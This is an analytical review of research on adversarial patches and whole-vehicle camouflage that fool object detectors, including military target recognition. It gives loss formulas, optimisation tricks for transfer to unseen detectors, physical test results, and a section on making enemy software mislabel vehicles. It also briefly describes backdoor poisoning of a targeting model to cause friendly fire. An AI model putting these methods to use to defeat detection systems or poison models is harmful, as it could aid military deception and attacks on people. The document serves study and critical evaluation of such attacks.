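A heavy smoothness penalty weakened the attack, as expected, but a moderate one more than doubled its effect. Wu and colleagues explain this more plausibly than Woo and Lee. The program shrinks a detailed patch before pasting it into the picture, so some of the patch's pixels hardly affect the result. The optimiser leaves those pixels largely at their random starting values unless the smoothness penalty ties them to their neighbours. Woo and Lee suggest that a patch with too little smoothing lacks the regularity it needs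 in the physical world, but that cannot explain these figures because the test was digital.

Woo and Lee did not vary the weight of the printability term, so their results do not show what it costs.

### On the vehicle or around it

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) adapted this objective to cars seen from above and compared two designs. One was a sheet measuring 1.19 by 0.84 metres for the roof. The other was a set of three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 cm wide, placed on the ground on three sides of the car. The strips require no change to the car and can be in place before it parks.

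Patterns on the ground can work because a detector's score for a box also depends on pixels outside it. Each layer of the network combines neighbouring values from the layer before, so after many layers a score depends on a wide area of the picture. This normally helps, because a road and a shadow are good evidence that a blurred rectangle is a car, but it also lets an attacker lower the car's score by changing what is next to it. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) describes a patch that made YOLOv3 miss virtually every object in the image, including objects far from the patch. This patch was optimised to suppress detections of everything else in the picture. Brown and colleagues, who had expected a patch to leave the rest of the picture unaffected, had in mind one optimised to look like a toaster.

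In digital tests on images of a side street, Du and colleagues' roof sheet cut the objectness of cars by 71% on average, compared with 29% for a random pattern of the same size. The ground strips cut it by 81%, compared with 22% for random strips. But the strips have almost twice the printed area of the roof sheet (about 1.9 square metres against 1.0), so the result does not show that the ground is a better place for a patch than the roof. When the group printed both designs, the roof sheet worked better. *ARMOR*, which trains car detectors to resist patches, uses the roof set-up.

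### Patches on aircraft in overhead images

Large military equipment is hard to cover with a net, and its outline may still show under one. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) examined whether a small patch could hide a whole aircraft from detection software. The Dutch research organisation TNO carried out the study with the Netherlands' defence ministry and three universities.

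They used 2,200 satellite and aerial images to optimise the patches and 850 to test them, and attacked a version of YOLOv2 trained on the same collection. Aircraft can point in any direction when seen from above, so the program rotated the patch through 360 degrees, and most of the resulting patterns were roughly circular. Each patch took about 30 hours to compute on one graphics card. They also tested a patch of random noise in every arrangement. The table gives the detector's average precision, which is 100% without a patch because they treated its detections on the original images as the correct answers.

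| Patch | Random noise | Optimised |
|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small, on the aircraft | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The large patch was a fifth of the width and height of the box around the aircraft, and the small patch was a tenth. At a threshold where one detection in five was a false alarm, the large patch hid every aircraft. But a patch of noise the same size removed nearly half of the average precision. The small patch is more impressive, because it removed more than half of the average precision while noise of that size did almost nothing. Two even smaller patches with about the same total area as the small patch worked no better.

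The size at which a pattern was optimised also affected how well it worked. Adhikari and colleagues found that a pattern optimised at the small size lowered average precision by 56.2 points compared with noise, while the large pattern shrunk to that size lowered it by only 23.6 points.

A single patch beside the aircraft had little effect, unlike Du and colleagues' strips, which surrounded a car on three sides and were tested against a different detector. Later work had more success with aircraft. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2022) also tested patches both on and beside them, and reports that average precision fell by up to 87.86% when the attacker knew the detector.

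Adhikari and colleagues did not print their patches, but they thought a real patch would probably have a similar effect. However, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) describes a trial in which a printed patch on the roof of a Jeep had no apparent effect.

### Making the patch harder to notice

The patches on the aircraft were brightly coloured. When Adhikari and colleagues added a penalty for colourfulness, the small patch lost much of its effect.

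Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, thought that armed forces were unlikely to use such conspicuous patches and objected that the larger ones stuck out beyond the aircraft's outline. Their program makes some changes to increase the detector's error and others to bring the patch's colours closer to the part of the picture it replaces. Without a patch, the detector had an mAP of 99.99. The new patch lowered this to 6.71, and one optimised without regard to colour lowered it to 7.27. Plain white and black squares lowered it to 68.64 and 69.54, respectively. The new patch's colour distance from the aircraft was also about a third smaller than that of the other optimised patch.

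Wise and Plested offer only thin evidence that an attacker can make a patch less visible without making it less effective. They used only five photographs and computed a separate patch for each, giving up Brown and colleagues' aim of one pattern for many pictures. They measured visibility only as a difference in colour and did not ask anyone to look for the patches. Their preliminary tests also show a clear trade-off between visibility and effectiveness. When the program worked on deceiving the detector only at every fourth step, the colour distance fell by about two thirds, but the detector's mAP rose to 67.56, which made the patch hardly better than a plain white square.

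Software can also detect patches. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) made 24 patches, some partly transparent, for cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone images. The patches lowered the vehicle detector's average F1 score, which combines missed objects and false alarms, from 0.55 to 0.38. A second detector, which Van Etten trained to find the patches, scored 0.68. On average, a patch was therefore easier to find than the vehicle would have been without it, and finding the patch reveals the vehicle's location.

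Two black-and-white patches almost escaped the second detector, with scores of 0.13 and 0.12. Van Etten attributes this to how different they were from the ten patches used to train the detector. A defender who has never seen a similar patch might miss such patches, though collecting more examples might help.

Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better in these tests but were also easier to spot. Some of their advantage may come from covering more of the vehicle, regardless of the pattern printed on them. Van Etten did not test this with unoptimised patches.

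### How much comes from covering the vehicle

Woo and Lee's digital results show how large this effect can be. They attacked a YOLOv3 car detector with full knowledge of the model and tested a random pattern in each position. The last column is calculated from their mAP figures.

| Position | No patch | Random | Optimised | Share of the fall that also occurs with a random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
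| On the roof | 56.22 | 20.01 | 5.98 | 72% |
| On three sides | 56.22 | 27.28 | 7.46 | 59% |
| On two sides | 56.22 | 39.65 | 10.85 | 37% |

An optimised patch lowered mAP from 56.22 to 5.98, but a sheet of random colours on the roof lowered it to 20.01, so nearly three quarters of the fall needs no optimisation. Random strips next to the car also lowered mAP considerably, although they hide none of the car. Nearby clutter evidently disturbs the detector as well, perhaps by making it draw boxes that fit badly.

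Woo and Lee conclude that the optimised patterns, rather than covering or placement, caused most of the drop. For the roof patch, their mAP figures suggest the opposite. Their objectness figures support the conclusion better, as the optimised roof patch cut the average score by 73% and the random one by 29%. For a car that starts at 0.95, these cuts would leave 0.26 and 0.67. With a threshold of 0.50, only the car with the random patch would still appear on the screen. Optimisation may therefore matter more to an operator than the mAP figures suggest, but Woo and Lee do not report how many cars the detector missed at a fixed threshold, which would settle the question.

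The two measures, mAP and objectness, can rank patches in opposite orders. Woo and Lee optimised some patches with simulated rain, fog and snow. On ordinary images, these patches lowered mAP more than the others in all three positions but lowered objectness less. Woo and Lee relied on objectness and concluded that simulated weather does not help the attacker.

The measured effect of optimising a patch also depends on the control. Wu and colleagues put grey patches and random ones on pictures of people and tested eight detectors. Grey lowered average precision more than random noise in every case. For one detector, average precision was 82.2 without a patch, 59.8 with noise, 50.0 with grey and 23.5 with a patch optimised against that detector. The optimised patch therefore lowered average precision by 36 points more than noise did, but only 27 points more than grey. The safest comparison is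 with the most effective of several unoptimised patterns. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) uses patches in 11 shades of grey as a baseline, and *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) uses both a black screen and random noise.

Liang and colleagues use a grey square as a control when they score a patch. They place the square on each target, keep only the images in which the model still detects the target, and calculate the share of those targets that the optimised patch hides. If a grey square hides 20 of 100 vehicles, and an optimised patch hides the same 20 and another 40, the raw success rate is 60%. The corrected rate is 50%, because the patch hides 40 of the 80 vehicles that the grey square did not.

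Under this stricter count, optimisation still has a large effect on some current models. In Liang and colleagues' digital tests on pictures of people, the corrected rate was 78% for YOLO11s and 65% for the newer YOLO26s, but only 18% for YOLO-World, a detector that finds objects from a text description. Rates for the vision-language models ranged from 9% to 58%. In every case, the attacker optimised the patch against the same model it was tested on.

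## Camouflage over the whole vehicle, and detectors the attacker has never seen

A patch on the roof works only against cameras that can see the roof. A flat patch shows its full area from directly above, but the visible area shrinks with the sine of the camera's elevation angle, to 50% at 30 degrees, 17% at 10 degrees and nothing at ground level. A patch on the left door shrinks in the same way as the camera moves towards the front of the car, and it can't be seen from the right. The rest of the car still looks normal, which may be enough for a detector to recognize it.

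Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, tested this on a type of self-driving-car model that combines images from six cameras into one map of the surroundings. In simulation, the model's average precision was 61.8% for a car in ordinary paint, 60.1% for the same car with adversarial patches, and 19.1% with a pattern over the whole body. The comparison puts the patches at a disadvantage because the group took them from an earlier paper without re-optimising them for this model.

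### Optimising a surface instead of a picture

The method for a whole vehicle extends the one behind the turtle. The attacker needs a 3D model of the vehicle and a texture to wrap round it. At each step, a program picks a camera position φ, and a renderer draws the car from there with the current texture T. The program then pastes the drawn car into a street scene, usually one from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator:

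$$I(T,\varphi) = S \cdot R(T,\varphi) + (1-S) \cdot B$$

R is the drawn car and B the background. S is a mask, which is 1 where a pixel belongs to the car and 0 everywhere else. The detector F processes the finished picture, and the program searches for the texture with the lowest average loss over all camera positions:

$$\min_{T} \; \mathbb{E}_{\varphi}\left[L(F(I(T,\varphi)))\right]$$

This is also expectation over transformation, but the loss is usually the detector's confidence in the box around the car. A differentiable renderer also carries the gradient from the pixels back to the texture automatically, a step that Athalye and colleagues had to work out separately for each pose.

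Ordinary graphics software makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a pixel shows the car or the road behind it, and a gradient cannot pass through these sudden jumps. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a renderer that blends the car and road gradually, so a pixel on the car's edge might be 70% car and 30% road.

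Unlike a flat patch, camouflage over the whole car is only partly visible in any one picture. The detector's loss has no effect on the hidden parts, but the smoothness penalty applies to the whole texture and gradually blurs what earlier views had built up there. Liu and colleagues therefore block changes to points that the camera cannot see. Without the block, the success rate against detectors not used in the optimisation fell from 80–82% to 70–74%. They count an attack as successful if the detector's confidence in the car falls below 50%.

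### From CAMOU to RAUCA

CAMOU, published in 2019, was one of the first methods of this kind. Its renderer could not pass gradients back, so its developers trained a neural network to imitate the renderer and used that network's gradients instead, as Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *R-PGA*. Most later methods use differentiable renderers, and each is designed to correct a weakness in earlier ones.

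*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these camouflage methods on a simulated Audi e-tron. The table gives YOLOv3's average precision at 10 metres, averaged over a full circle round the car and eight elevation angles.

| Pattern | What the method added | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 90.2% |
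| FCA (2022) | Covers the whole body, for distant and partly hidden cars | 52.6% |
| DTA (2022) | Simulates shadows and similar effects | 54.5% |
| ACTIVE (2023) | Wraps the pattern in a way that suits more vehicles | 32.2% |
| RAUCA (2024) | Simulates weather and changing light | 13.2% |
| Liang and colleagues (2025) | Corrects for distance and conflicting views | 2.2% |

The group with the best result ran the comparison that suggests steady progress, after converting the older patterns to a common format.

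The averages also hide how much the results depend on the camera's height. At an elevation of 60 degrees, YOLOv3 had an average precision of only 45% for the plain car, and each of the five patterns cut that to less than 4%. This is not strong evidence about drones, because the detector was trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and one trained on overhead images would presumably find the plain car much more often. At ground level the plain car scored 98%, which FCA lowered to only 93%, RAUCA to 39% and the newest pattern to 13%. Liang and colleagues attribute the weaker effect at low angles to parts that the pattern does not cover, such as the tyres.

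### Views that call for different changes

Liang and colleagues' 2025 method addresses two faults in the usual optimisation. One is that a distant car fills fewer pixels than a nearby one, so the gradient reaches only scattered points of the texture and leaves those between them unchanged. The method therefore copies the gradient of each point the camera sampled to its unsampled neighbours within a set radius.

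The other fault arises when views disagree. Take a texture with only two points. From the view in which the attack is doing worst, the most useful change is (2, 0), which brightens the first point by two levels. From an easier view it is (−1, 2). The plain average is (0.5, 1), so the hardest view loses most of the change it needs at the first point. Liang and colleagues sort the views by their loss, start with the hardest, and remove from each later gradient g any part that lies along the earlier ones:

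$$g_i^{\perp} = g_i - \sum_{j<i} \frac{g_i \cdot g_j^{\perp}}{\lVert g_j^{\perp} \rVert^2} \, g_j^{\perp}$$

In the example, the dot product of the two gradients is −2 and the squared length of the first is 4. The second gradient therefore becomes (−1, 2) + 0.5 × (2, 0) = (0, 2), and the average becomes (1, 1). The first point now changes twice as much, and the easier view still benefits overall. The same step also prevents two almost identical views from counting twice.

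Uneven sampling was the larger problem. With neither correction, YOLOv3's average precision was 11.8%. Removing the conflicts between views alone lowered it to 8.6%, copying gradients to neighbouring points alone lowered it to 3.5%, and doing both gave the 2.2% in the table.

### Changing light

Lou and colleagues printed several of these patterns on stickers, put them on a 1:24 scale model of an Audi Q5 and photographed it from 20 to 50 cm away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres from a real car. They took roughly 1,200 pictures of each pattern. The table gives YOLOv3's average precision.

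| Pattern | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% | 92% |
| DTA | 79% | 80% | 91% |
| ACTIVE | 35% | 24% | 40% |
| Liang and colleagues | 64% | 23% | 82% |
| Lou and colleagues | 30% | 18% | 36% |

The 2025 pattern, which had almost eliminated detections in its developers' simulator, worked well in normal light but hardly at all in low light. On average it did worse than ACTIVE, a pattern two years older that it had easily beaten in simulation. This may be partly because its developers computed it for a different Audi. It is unclear how much this matters. Liu and colleagues show examples of an SUV's pattern fooling detectors on a sports car and a minibus, but Lyu and colleagues say a different class of vehicle requires a new optimisation. A poor fit cannot explain the sensitivity to light, because the car was the same in all three columns.

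A camera records paint and light together, so paint that reflects 80% of the light looks the same at half brightness as paint that reflects 40% at full brightness. Lou and colleagues rebuild the car from photographs as a cloud of small, partly transparent blobs, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting. The technique usually lets each blob's colour vary with the viewing direction. In an earlier version of their attack, which allowed this, the optimiser produced a different pattern for each camera position, which no coat of paint could reproduce. The new version stores each blob's own colour, roughness and metallic shine, and calculates the light separately. The optimiser can change only the blob's own colour, and the program can show the same paint in any light.

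They also changed the optimisation's objective, because a pattern that works well on average can still fail badly from a few positions, and an enemy may look from one of them. The program keeps a difficulty score, s, for every combination of angle, distance and lighting. Each time it uses a combination, it resets that score to halfway between the old score and the latest loss. It then draws combinations with a probability proportional to e^s, so a side view with a score of 1.2 comes up 2.7 times as often as a rear view with a score of 0.2. Lou and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to minimising a smooth upper bound on the worst loss.

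In simulation, over six kinds of weather and lighting, four distances and ten elevation angles, the pattern lowered YOLOv3's average precision from 52.5% to 2.3%. Across six detectors, the mean average precision with the pattern was 6.8%. It rose to 9.7% without the emphasis on difficult combinations and to 12.6% without the separate treatment of light. On the model car, the new pattern gave the lowest average precision in all three kinds of light, but the detector's average precision was still twice as high in low light as in normal light, and the pattern's lead over ACTIVE was only about 4 percentage points.

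### Patterns that people find less suspicious

Most of these patterns are blotches of bright colour that a soldier would notice at once. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* starts instead with ordinary camouflage. Its image generator first learns to recolour a vehicle in a photograph so that it resembles its surroundings but keeps its shape and shading. A second round of training adds a loss that pushes the detector towards labelling the vehicle as background.

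The generator can copy either the area right next to the vehicle or something typical of the scene, such as grass along a motorway. The second option makes more sense for a vehicle that moves, since nobody could repaint it for each new location.

The researchers, two of them from the US Army Research Laboratory, also report results without the second round of training as a control. The figures are average precision on aerial photographs of cars in New Zealand.

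| Detector and style | Original photo | Recoloured only | Recoloured and optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, nearby area | 98.3% | 92.4% | 18.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, typical scene element | 98.3% | 77.2% | 27.5% |
| ViTDet, nearby area | 97.8% | 85.2% | 13.7% |
| ViTDet, typical scene element | 97.8% | 52.9% | 11.1% |

Optimisation accounts for most of the fall in three rows. In the last row, about half of it comes from recolouring alone.

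To test the camouflage on people, the researchers asked participants which of three edited vehicles best matched the style of a reference area. Participants chose the new method's vehicle in 53% of cases when the reference was the nearby area and in 85% when it was a typical scene element. This measures how well the colours match, but a sentry has to notice that a vehicle is there, and the researchers did not time how long participants took to find one.

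Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Unnoticed Yet Effective*, asked volunteers more directly how natural the vehicle looked. Their pattern scored 6.0 out of 10, against 3.7 for FCA and 2.4 for CAMOU. They first compute a texture that matches city backgrounds on average, then alter it to make a general-purpose vision model give less attention to the car and more to the background. A second model, trained on 5,000 naturalness ratings from GPT-4o, penalises changes that look odd.

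Making the pattern look natural weakens the attack. In simulation, the detector YOLOv8 had an average precision of 56% for the plain car, 22% with the finished pattern, and 12% when Xie and colleagues dropped the constraints on appearance. Their background texture is a useful control because it shows how much precision falls without the attack. The texture alone lowered YOLOv8's average precision only to 45%, but it lowered that of Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, from 61% to 34%. The finished pattern lowered Grounding DINO's average precision to 12%, so the texture alone could account for more than half of that drop.

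### Model cars and one full-size Audi

All six of these groups tested their patterns on physical objects, but none of them painted a full-size vehicle.

| Study | Object | How the pattern got onto it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 1:24 model Audi e-tron | Printed | Weaker than in simulation |
| Lou and colleagues | 1:24 model Audi Q5 | Printed stickers | Average precision fell from 91% to 28% |
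| Liu and colleagues | 1:18 model car | Printed plastic film | Confidence fell below 50% in 66–73% of tests |
| *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack* | 18 cm 3D-printed models | Projector | All 15 vehicles fell below the threshold |
| Xie and colleagues | Toy truck | Printed paper | Little or no effect |
| Lyu and colleagues | Full-size Audi | Printed stickers | 42–64% of detections lost |

The perfect score in the projector test is the least informative result. The researchers projected each image onto the models in near darkness and photographed it from next to the projector, so the test left out changes of angle and daylight. They also set the detector's confidence threshold unusually high, at 0.948 for the aerial scenes and 0.806 for the others. Some hidden vehicles had confidences of up to about 0.55 in the aerial scenes and 0.71 in the others, so a detector with a threshold of 0.50 might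 have reported them.

The effect seen in simulation almost disappeared on the toy truck. Grounding DINO's score fell only from 0.92 to 0.80, and YOLOv8's rose from 0.74 to 0.84, so YOLOv8 recognised the camouflaged truck better than the plain one. Xie and colleagues describe the pattern as effective in real-world scenarios, but their figures support this only for its appearance, which GPT-4o rated higher than that of any other pattern tested.

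The full-size Audi is the best evidence in the table. Lyu and colleagues built a platform with six cameras arranged as on a self-driving car. They recorded 150 samples each of the Audi in normal paint, with stickers of their own pattern, and with stickers of CNCA, an earlier pattern designed against ordinary detectors. Of the cars a model detected in normal paint, they counted how many it missed with stickers.

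| Model | CNCA | New pattern |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base (used in the optimisation) | 30% | 50% |
| BEVFormer-small | 29% | 47% |
| BEVDet-R50 | 43% | 64% |
| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | 35% | 42% |

The pattern made the models miss about half of the cars they would otherwise have found. A box that overlapped the car too little counted as a miss, so the models may have detected some of the "missed" cars but placed them slightly wrong. Lyu's group did not test the Audi with an unoptimised pattern. CNCA comes closest to a control, because its developers optimised it for a different kind of model. It removed 29% to 43% of detections, and some of that effect may come simply from covering a car in strange colours.

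### What knowledge of the target is worth

In the RAND experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the white-box attack reduced the classifier's accuracy by 65 percentage points and the black-box attack reduced it by 55, so complete knowledge of the model added only 10 points. If that held for target recognition, keeping a model secret would give it little protection.

The CIFAR-10 pictures are a weak basis for such a conclusion. Each measures 32 by 32 pixels, and one object fills most of it. At that size a model can learn little except rough shapes and colours, so two separately trained models probably rely on much the same features, and a change that misleads one will often mislead the other. A military detector has to find a vehicle in a frame with perhaps a thousand times as many pixels, and it can use details that CIFAR-10 pictures are too small to show. The RAND classifier also misclassified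 a quarter of clean images, while others have long exceeded 95% accuracy on the same pictures. A model with that error rate is probably easy to push into further mistakes.

Recent tests on full-size detectors nevertheless give a figure that at first looks similar. Liang and colleagues optimised their pattern against YOLOv3 and tested it on five other detectors in simulation.

| Detector | Plain car | With pattern | Points lost |
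|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (known) | 90.2% | 2.2% | 88 |
| YOLOX | 95.3% | 22.7% | 73 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.7% | 14.6% | 81 |
| Mask R-CNN | 97.7% | 28.1% | 70 |
| DETR | 97.6% | 6.3% | 91 |
| PVT | 90.4% | 28.3% | 62 |

The five unseen detectors lost 75 points on average, only 13 fewer than the known one. DETR and PVT are based on transformers, networks that directly relate distant parts of a picture to one another. This design gave no consistent protection, as DETR lost more than YOLOv3 and PVT lost the least.

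But all six detectors were trained on the same public photographs, the COCO collection. They counted as unseen because the attacker had not used them, but the attacker still knew what they were trained on. That would not be true of an army's detector. The Ukrainian ministry's models, for example, are trained on millions of battlefield frames that an enemy does not have. The RAND experiment, despite its limits, did vary the training data.

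### Optimising against several detectors at once

An attacker who does not know the target can at least avoid relying on a single substitute. Liu and colleagues choose several substitutes by how much their gradients differ. For one picture of the car, they calculate the change that each detector's gradient calls for and compare the directions:

$$\mathrm{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a \rVert \, \lVert g_b \rVert}$$

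A value of 1 means that the same change to the paint would work against both detectors, 0 means that the changes that would work against each are unrelated, and −1 means that they are opposite. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN are similar, and a pattern optimised against both transferred poorly because the second detector added little to the first. The group settled on four dissimilar detectors (YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet), and adding a fifth brought hardly any improvement.

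Gradients from dissimilar detectors often point toward opposite changes to the texture. As with conflicting views, the remedy is to adjust the gradients before combining them, but here the program adjusts them separately for each small square of the texture, because they may match on the roof and conflict on the doors. It also gives more weight to whichever detector is currently hardest to fool. Dividing the texture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels raised the success rate on unseen convolutional detectors, the older design, from 71% to 82%, and on unseen transformer detectors from 74% to 80%.

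Attacking the detectors' intermediate layers as well as their final scores also helped the attack transfer to unseen detectors. Different detectors turn similar internal features into scores in different ways, so a pattern that disturbs only the scores may be specific to one of them. When Liu and colleagues removed the intermediate-layer term from the loss, success on unseen detectors fell by 13 to 15 points.

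Lyu and colleagues use the same idea. Their loss compares the model's internal map of a scene with its map of the same scene without the car, and the optimiser minimises the difference in the area around the car. The car takes up about 3% of the map, and the pattern had almost no effect when they compared whole maps. Attacking the internal map lowered average precision from 61.8% to 19.1%, while attacking the detection scores directly lowered it only to 56.4%. Most of the unseen detectors in their simulations were versions of BEVFormer, the model they had attacked, so the BEVDet results on the real Audi are better evidence of transfer.

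### Open-vocabulary and vision-language models

Some newer models, called foundation models, have learned from much larger and more varied collections of pictures and text. They come closest to a target whose training data the attacker does not share. Lou and colleagues tested their YOLOv3 pattern on two of them in simulation. The average precision of GLIP, another detector that works from text descriptions, fell from 94% to 67%, and that of DINO fell from 90% to 74%. YOLOv3 had lost 50 points to the same pattern. GLIP and DINO still detected the car under most conditions.

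Xie and colleagues report a much larger fall for Grounding DINO, from 61% to 12%, which seems to contradict this. But an attack can look much stronger than it is when the model already performs poorly. In their simulated scenes, the detector already detected the plain car poorly, and a background texture with no attack in it nearly halved its average precision. On photographs of the toy truck, where it started at 0.92, it lost little.

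*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack* reports the largest falls in accuracy for vision-language models, which were asked whether a picture contained a vehicle. Patterns optimised against ordinary detectors cut accuracy from 96% to 11% on aerial photographs and from 88% to about 32% on everyday ones. These results are digital, and the generator made a new pattern for each photograph to suit a single viewpoint, whereas a real vehicle would need one pattern that works from all sides. The researchers also did not test these models on the vehicles they had only recoloured, so much of the fall may be ordinary camouflage, because a car the colour of the trees beside it is hard for any model to detect.

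## Hiding a vehicle and making it look like the other side's

Nearly all the vehicle patterns so far were meant to stop a detector from finding the vehicle. The turtle's pattern instead made a classifier give one particular wrong label. Making an enemy tank pass as a friendly one would require that kind of error, and success at hiding cars is weak evidence that anyone can produce it.

### Four kinds of error

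A detector can miss a vehicle, mistake its type, assign it to the wrong side, or report a vehicle where there is none. Suppose a detector has three labels for trucks and reports an object only if one of those labels scores at least 0.50. The table gives invented scores for a hostile truck in ordinary paint and with three patterns.

| Paint | Hostile truck | Friendly truck | Civilian truck | On the screen |
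|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | Hostile truck |
| Pattern A | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | Nothing |
| Pattern B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | Civilian truck |
| Pattern C | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | Friendly truck |

To hide the truck, the attacker has to lower the "hostile truck" score by just over 0.40, and it doesn't matter much which other scores rise as a result. Making the truck look friendly takes a change of about the same size, a rise of 0.44 in the "friendly" score, but far fewer patterns can shift the probability to a chosen label. Pattern B lowers the hostile score as much as pattern C does but doesn't make the truck look friendly. Liu and colleagues counted any fall in confidence below 50% as a success, so they would have counted all three patterns.

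In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, the legal scholar Kwik (2024) likewise argues that, in military use, the more specific the error an army needs, the harder it is to cause and the less the army can rely on it. He adds that the army trying to fool the enemy's software usually can't see the label the software produces. It might learn that drones no longer attack its trucks without finding out whether the drones fail to detect them or mistake them for ambulances.

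The value of the extra precision depends on who acts on the label. A drone that attacks only hostile trucks would spare the vehicle in all three cases. A "friendly" label is more valuable when a person is also watching, because it may prevent the second look that an unlabeled truck-shaped object invites. A wrong type helps only if the enemy would leave that type alone.

For the fourth error, the attacker has the opposite task of creating a high score where there was none. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a patch that made a detector report stop signs that were not there. The patch's loss function first produced a new box and then pushed that box towards the label "stop sign". An army could use false detections of vehicles to draw fire, as it does with ordinary decoys.

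### What a picture can show about allegiance

A picture can show a vehicle's type and markings, but not which side its crew is on. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both use the Soviet-designed T-72 tank, and some of Ukraine's were captured from Russia. Even a sharp photograph of an unmarked T-72 may not contain enough information for any model to tell which side it belongs to.

A developer could still train a model with separate labels for Russian and Ukrainian T-72s. The model would have to rely on features that happen to be associated with one side, such as the letter Z that Russian units painted on their vehicles in 2022, a particular modernised version, extra armour, or the shape of an anti-drone cage. It might also learn coincidences in the training pictures. If most of the Russian tanks had been filmed from above by drones and most of the Ukrainian ones from the ground by soldiers,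 the camera angle would predict the label well in training but not at the front.

If the label for a vehicle's side depends on a painted letter, anyone can change it with ordinary paint, without an optimised pattern. The label will also be wrong, without any deception, when units change their signs or capture each other's vehicles. The Ukrainian ministry's description of its training frames lists types, such as tanks and artillery. Software that identifies only the type needs other information to determine the side, and often that may be only whose territory the vehicle is in.

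Radio identification can supply some evidence of which side a vehicle is on. One side's equipment sends a coded challenge, and a transponder that holds the right secret key sends back a valid reply. A valid reply is strong evidence that the vehicle is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, since the transponder may be broken, switched off or jammed, and a civilian vehicle never had one. Friendly vehicles also regularly radio their coordinates to a shared map, so an operator can check whether a friendly tank should be where the camera has found one. These reports can be late, and an enemy can jam them too.

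Paint affects neither method, so a hostile T-72 whose pattern produced the label "friendly" would still give no valid reply and would not appear on the map. This protects the deceived side only if the weapon uses at least one of these methods, and a cheap attack drone may have only a camera.

Someone who wants to make friend and enemy hard to tell apart may therefore do better to tamper with the map. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 15*, an invented case from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, one state hacks its enemy's force-tracking system and swaps the two sides' symbols. A controller on the ground gives the enemy's pilots the correct positions, but the map contradicts him, and the pilots suspend the attack. Their rules of engagement require this when there is doubt, so the false symbols did not have to convince anyone.

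### Who can put a pattern on which vehicle

An army can paint its own vehicles to try to have them missed or mistaken for civilian or friendly ones. Making the enemy's software fire on the enemy's own vehicles is much harder, because the pattern has to be on or near those vehicles. Du and colleagues lowered a car's detection score by laying patterned strips on the ground beside it. Making the software classify a friendly vehicle as hostile from the roadside would take more than lowering a score, and they did not attempt it.

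Kwik's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), written for the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy, includes causing friendly fire among six possible military uses of such attacks. In his example, the attacker poisons the model instead of painting anything, corrupting its training data so that it mistakes its owner's tanks for the enemy's. In the longer article, Kwik suggests that this would probably require a backdoor, a form of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until it encounters a chosen trigger. Without a trigger, the owners would soon notice their systems shooting at each other. A backdoor makes the visual part easier because the attacker chooses in advance what the model will react to, but the attacker also needs access to the training data and a way to get the trigger into view.

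An attacker can also have other people carry the pattern. Kwik's 2024 piece for the Lieber Institute opens with a fictional massacre in which an occupying army's automatic guns fire on villagers carrying turtle figurines, which the guns' software misclassified as rifles. A vendor had handed out the figurines at the market. For this to work, small figurines would have to fool a detector at the range of a sentry gun. The MIT experiment did not show that they can, since it used a classifier and close-up photographs.

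In their RAND study, Zhang and colleagues examined only attacks that hide objects. They found many of these operationally infeasible because the attacker has to know too much and has no practical way to deliver the attack. To make the enemy's model label a vehicle as friendly, the attacker must also know whether the model has a "friendly" label. If the enemy determines allegiance from a map or a radio reply instead, the model has no "friendly" score for a pattern to raise.

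### A patch that turned cars into buses

The closest experiment comes from civilian traffic control. In *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch*, Shapira, Bitton and colleagues (2022) tried to make a traffic camera's detector classify any car with a printed patch on its bonnet as a bus, which a smart traffic system might give priority at the lights. They describe this as the first attack that uses a patch on an object to make a detector give that object a chosen wrong label.

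Relabelling turned out to need a different objective from hiding. For a single box with a car score c and a bus score b, and leaving out the usual smoothness term, the program minimises

$$L = 0.2\,[-\log(1-c)] + 0.8\,[-\log b]$$

The first part shrinks as the car score falls, and the second shrinks as the bus score rises. A box with c = 0.90 and b = 0.05 has a loss of 2.86. Cutting the car score alone to 0.20 lowers the loss only to 2.44, while raising the bus score alone to 0.40 lowers it to 1.19, so the optimiser mainly raises the bus score. Shapira and colleagues chose these weights because if the car score fell too fast, the box would have no high score and the detector would discard it. The car would then go undetected instead of being labelled a bus.

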